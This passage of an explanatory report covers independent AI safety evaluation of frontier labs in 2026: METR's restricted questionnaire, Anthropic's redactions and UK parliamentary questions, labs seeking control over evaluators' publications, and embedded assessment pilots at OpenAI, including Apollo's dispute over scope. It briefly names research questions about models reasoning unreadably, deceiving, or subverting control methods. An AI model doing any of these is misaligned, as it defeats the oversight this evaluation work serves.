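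The METR evaluator who ran the project described its limits in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and each question had to be obviously connected to the risk of misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But a request to describe the training process in detail was not allowed, although the answer might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

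Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers before METR saw them. For months afterwards, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager how the work was going. Secrecy delayed the criticism that research normally gets from colleagues. When the small group could talk to more people, considerations came up that it had missed.

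The redactions became heavier as METR's questions got closer to commercial secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

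A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing information or the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Anthropic's reason has some merit. Evidence about how AI speeds up research at one lab could well help another lab speed up its own, which would intensify the race METR is worried about. But withholding it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about these companies, because nobody else can check the evidence.

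### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person who had dealt with the labs said the information they most wanted to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

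Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

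The companies also worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time. This would protect capability secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from noticing that two labs were running the same safety experiment, or that one had already fixed a problem the other was still struggling with.

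Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. These agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access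 as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that other safety researchers agreed it fell far short.

Apollo Research had the most ambitious plan. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. They would look at training, tests and models in use inside the company. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

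Apollo used that right within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models would act against their users or whether the safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope, and they know about the dispute only because Apollo had negotiated permission to talk about it.
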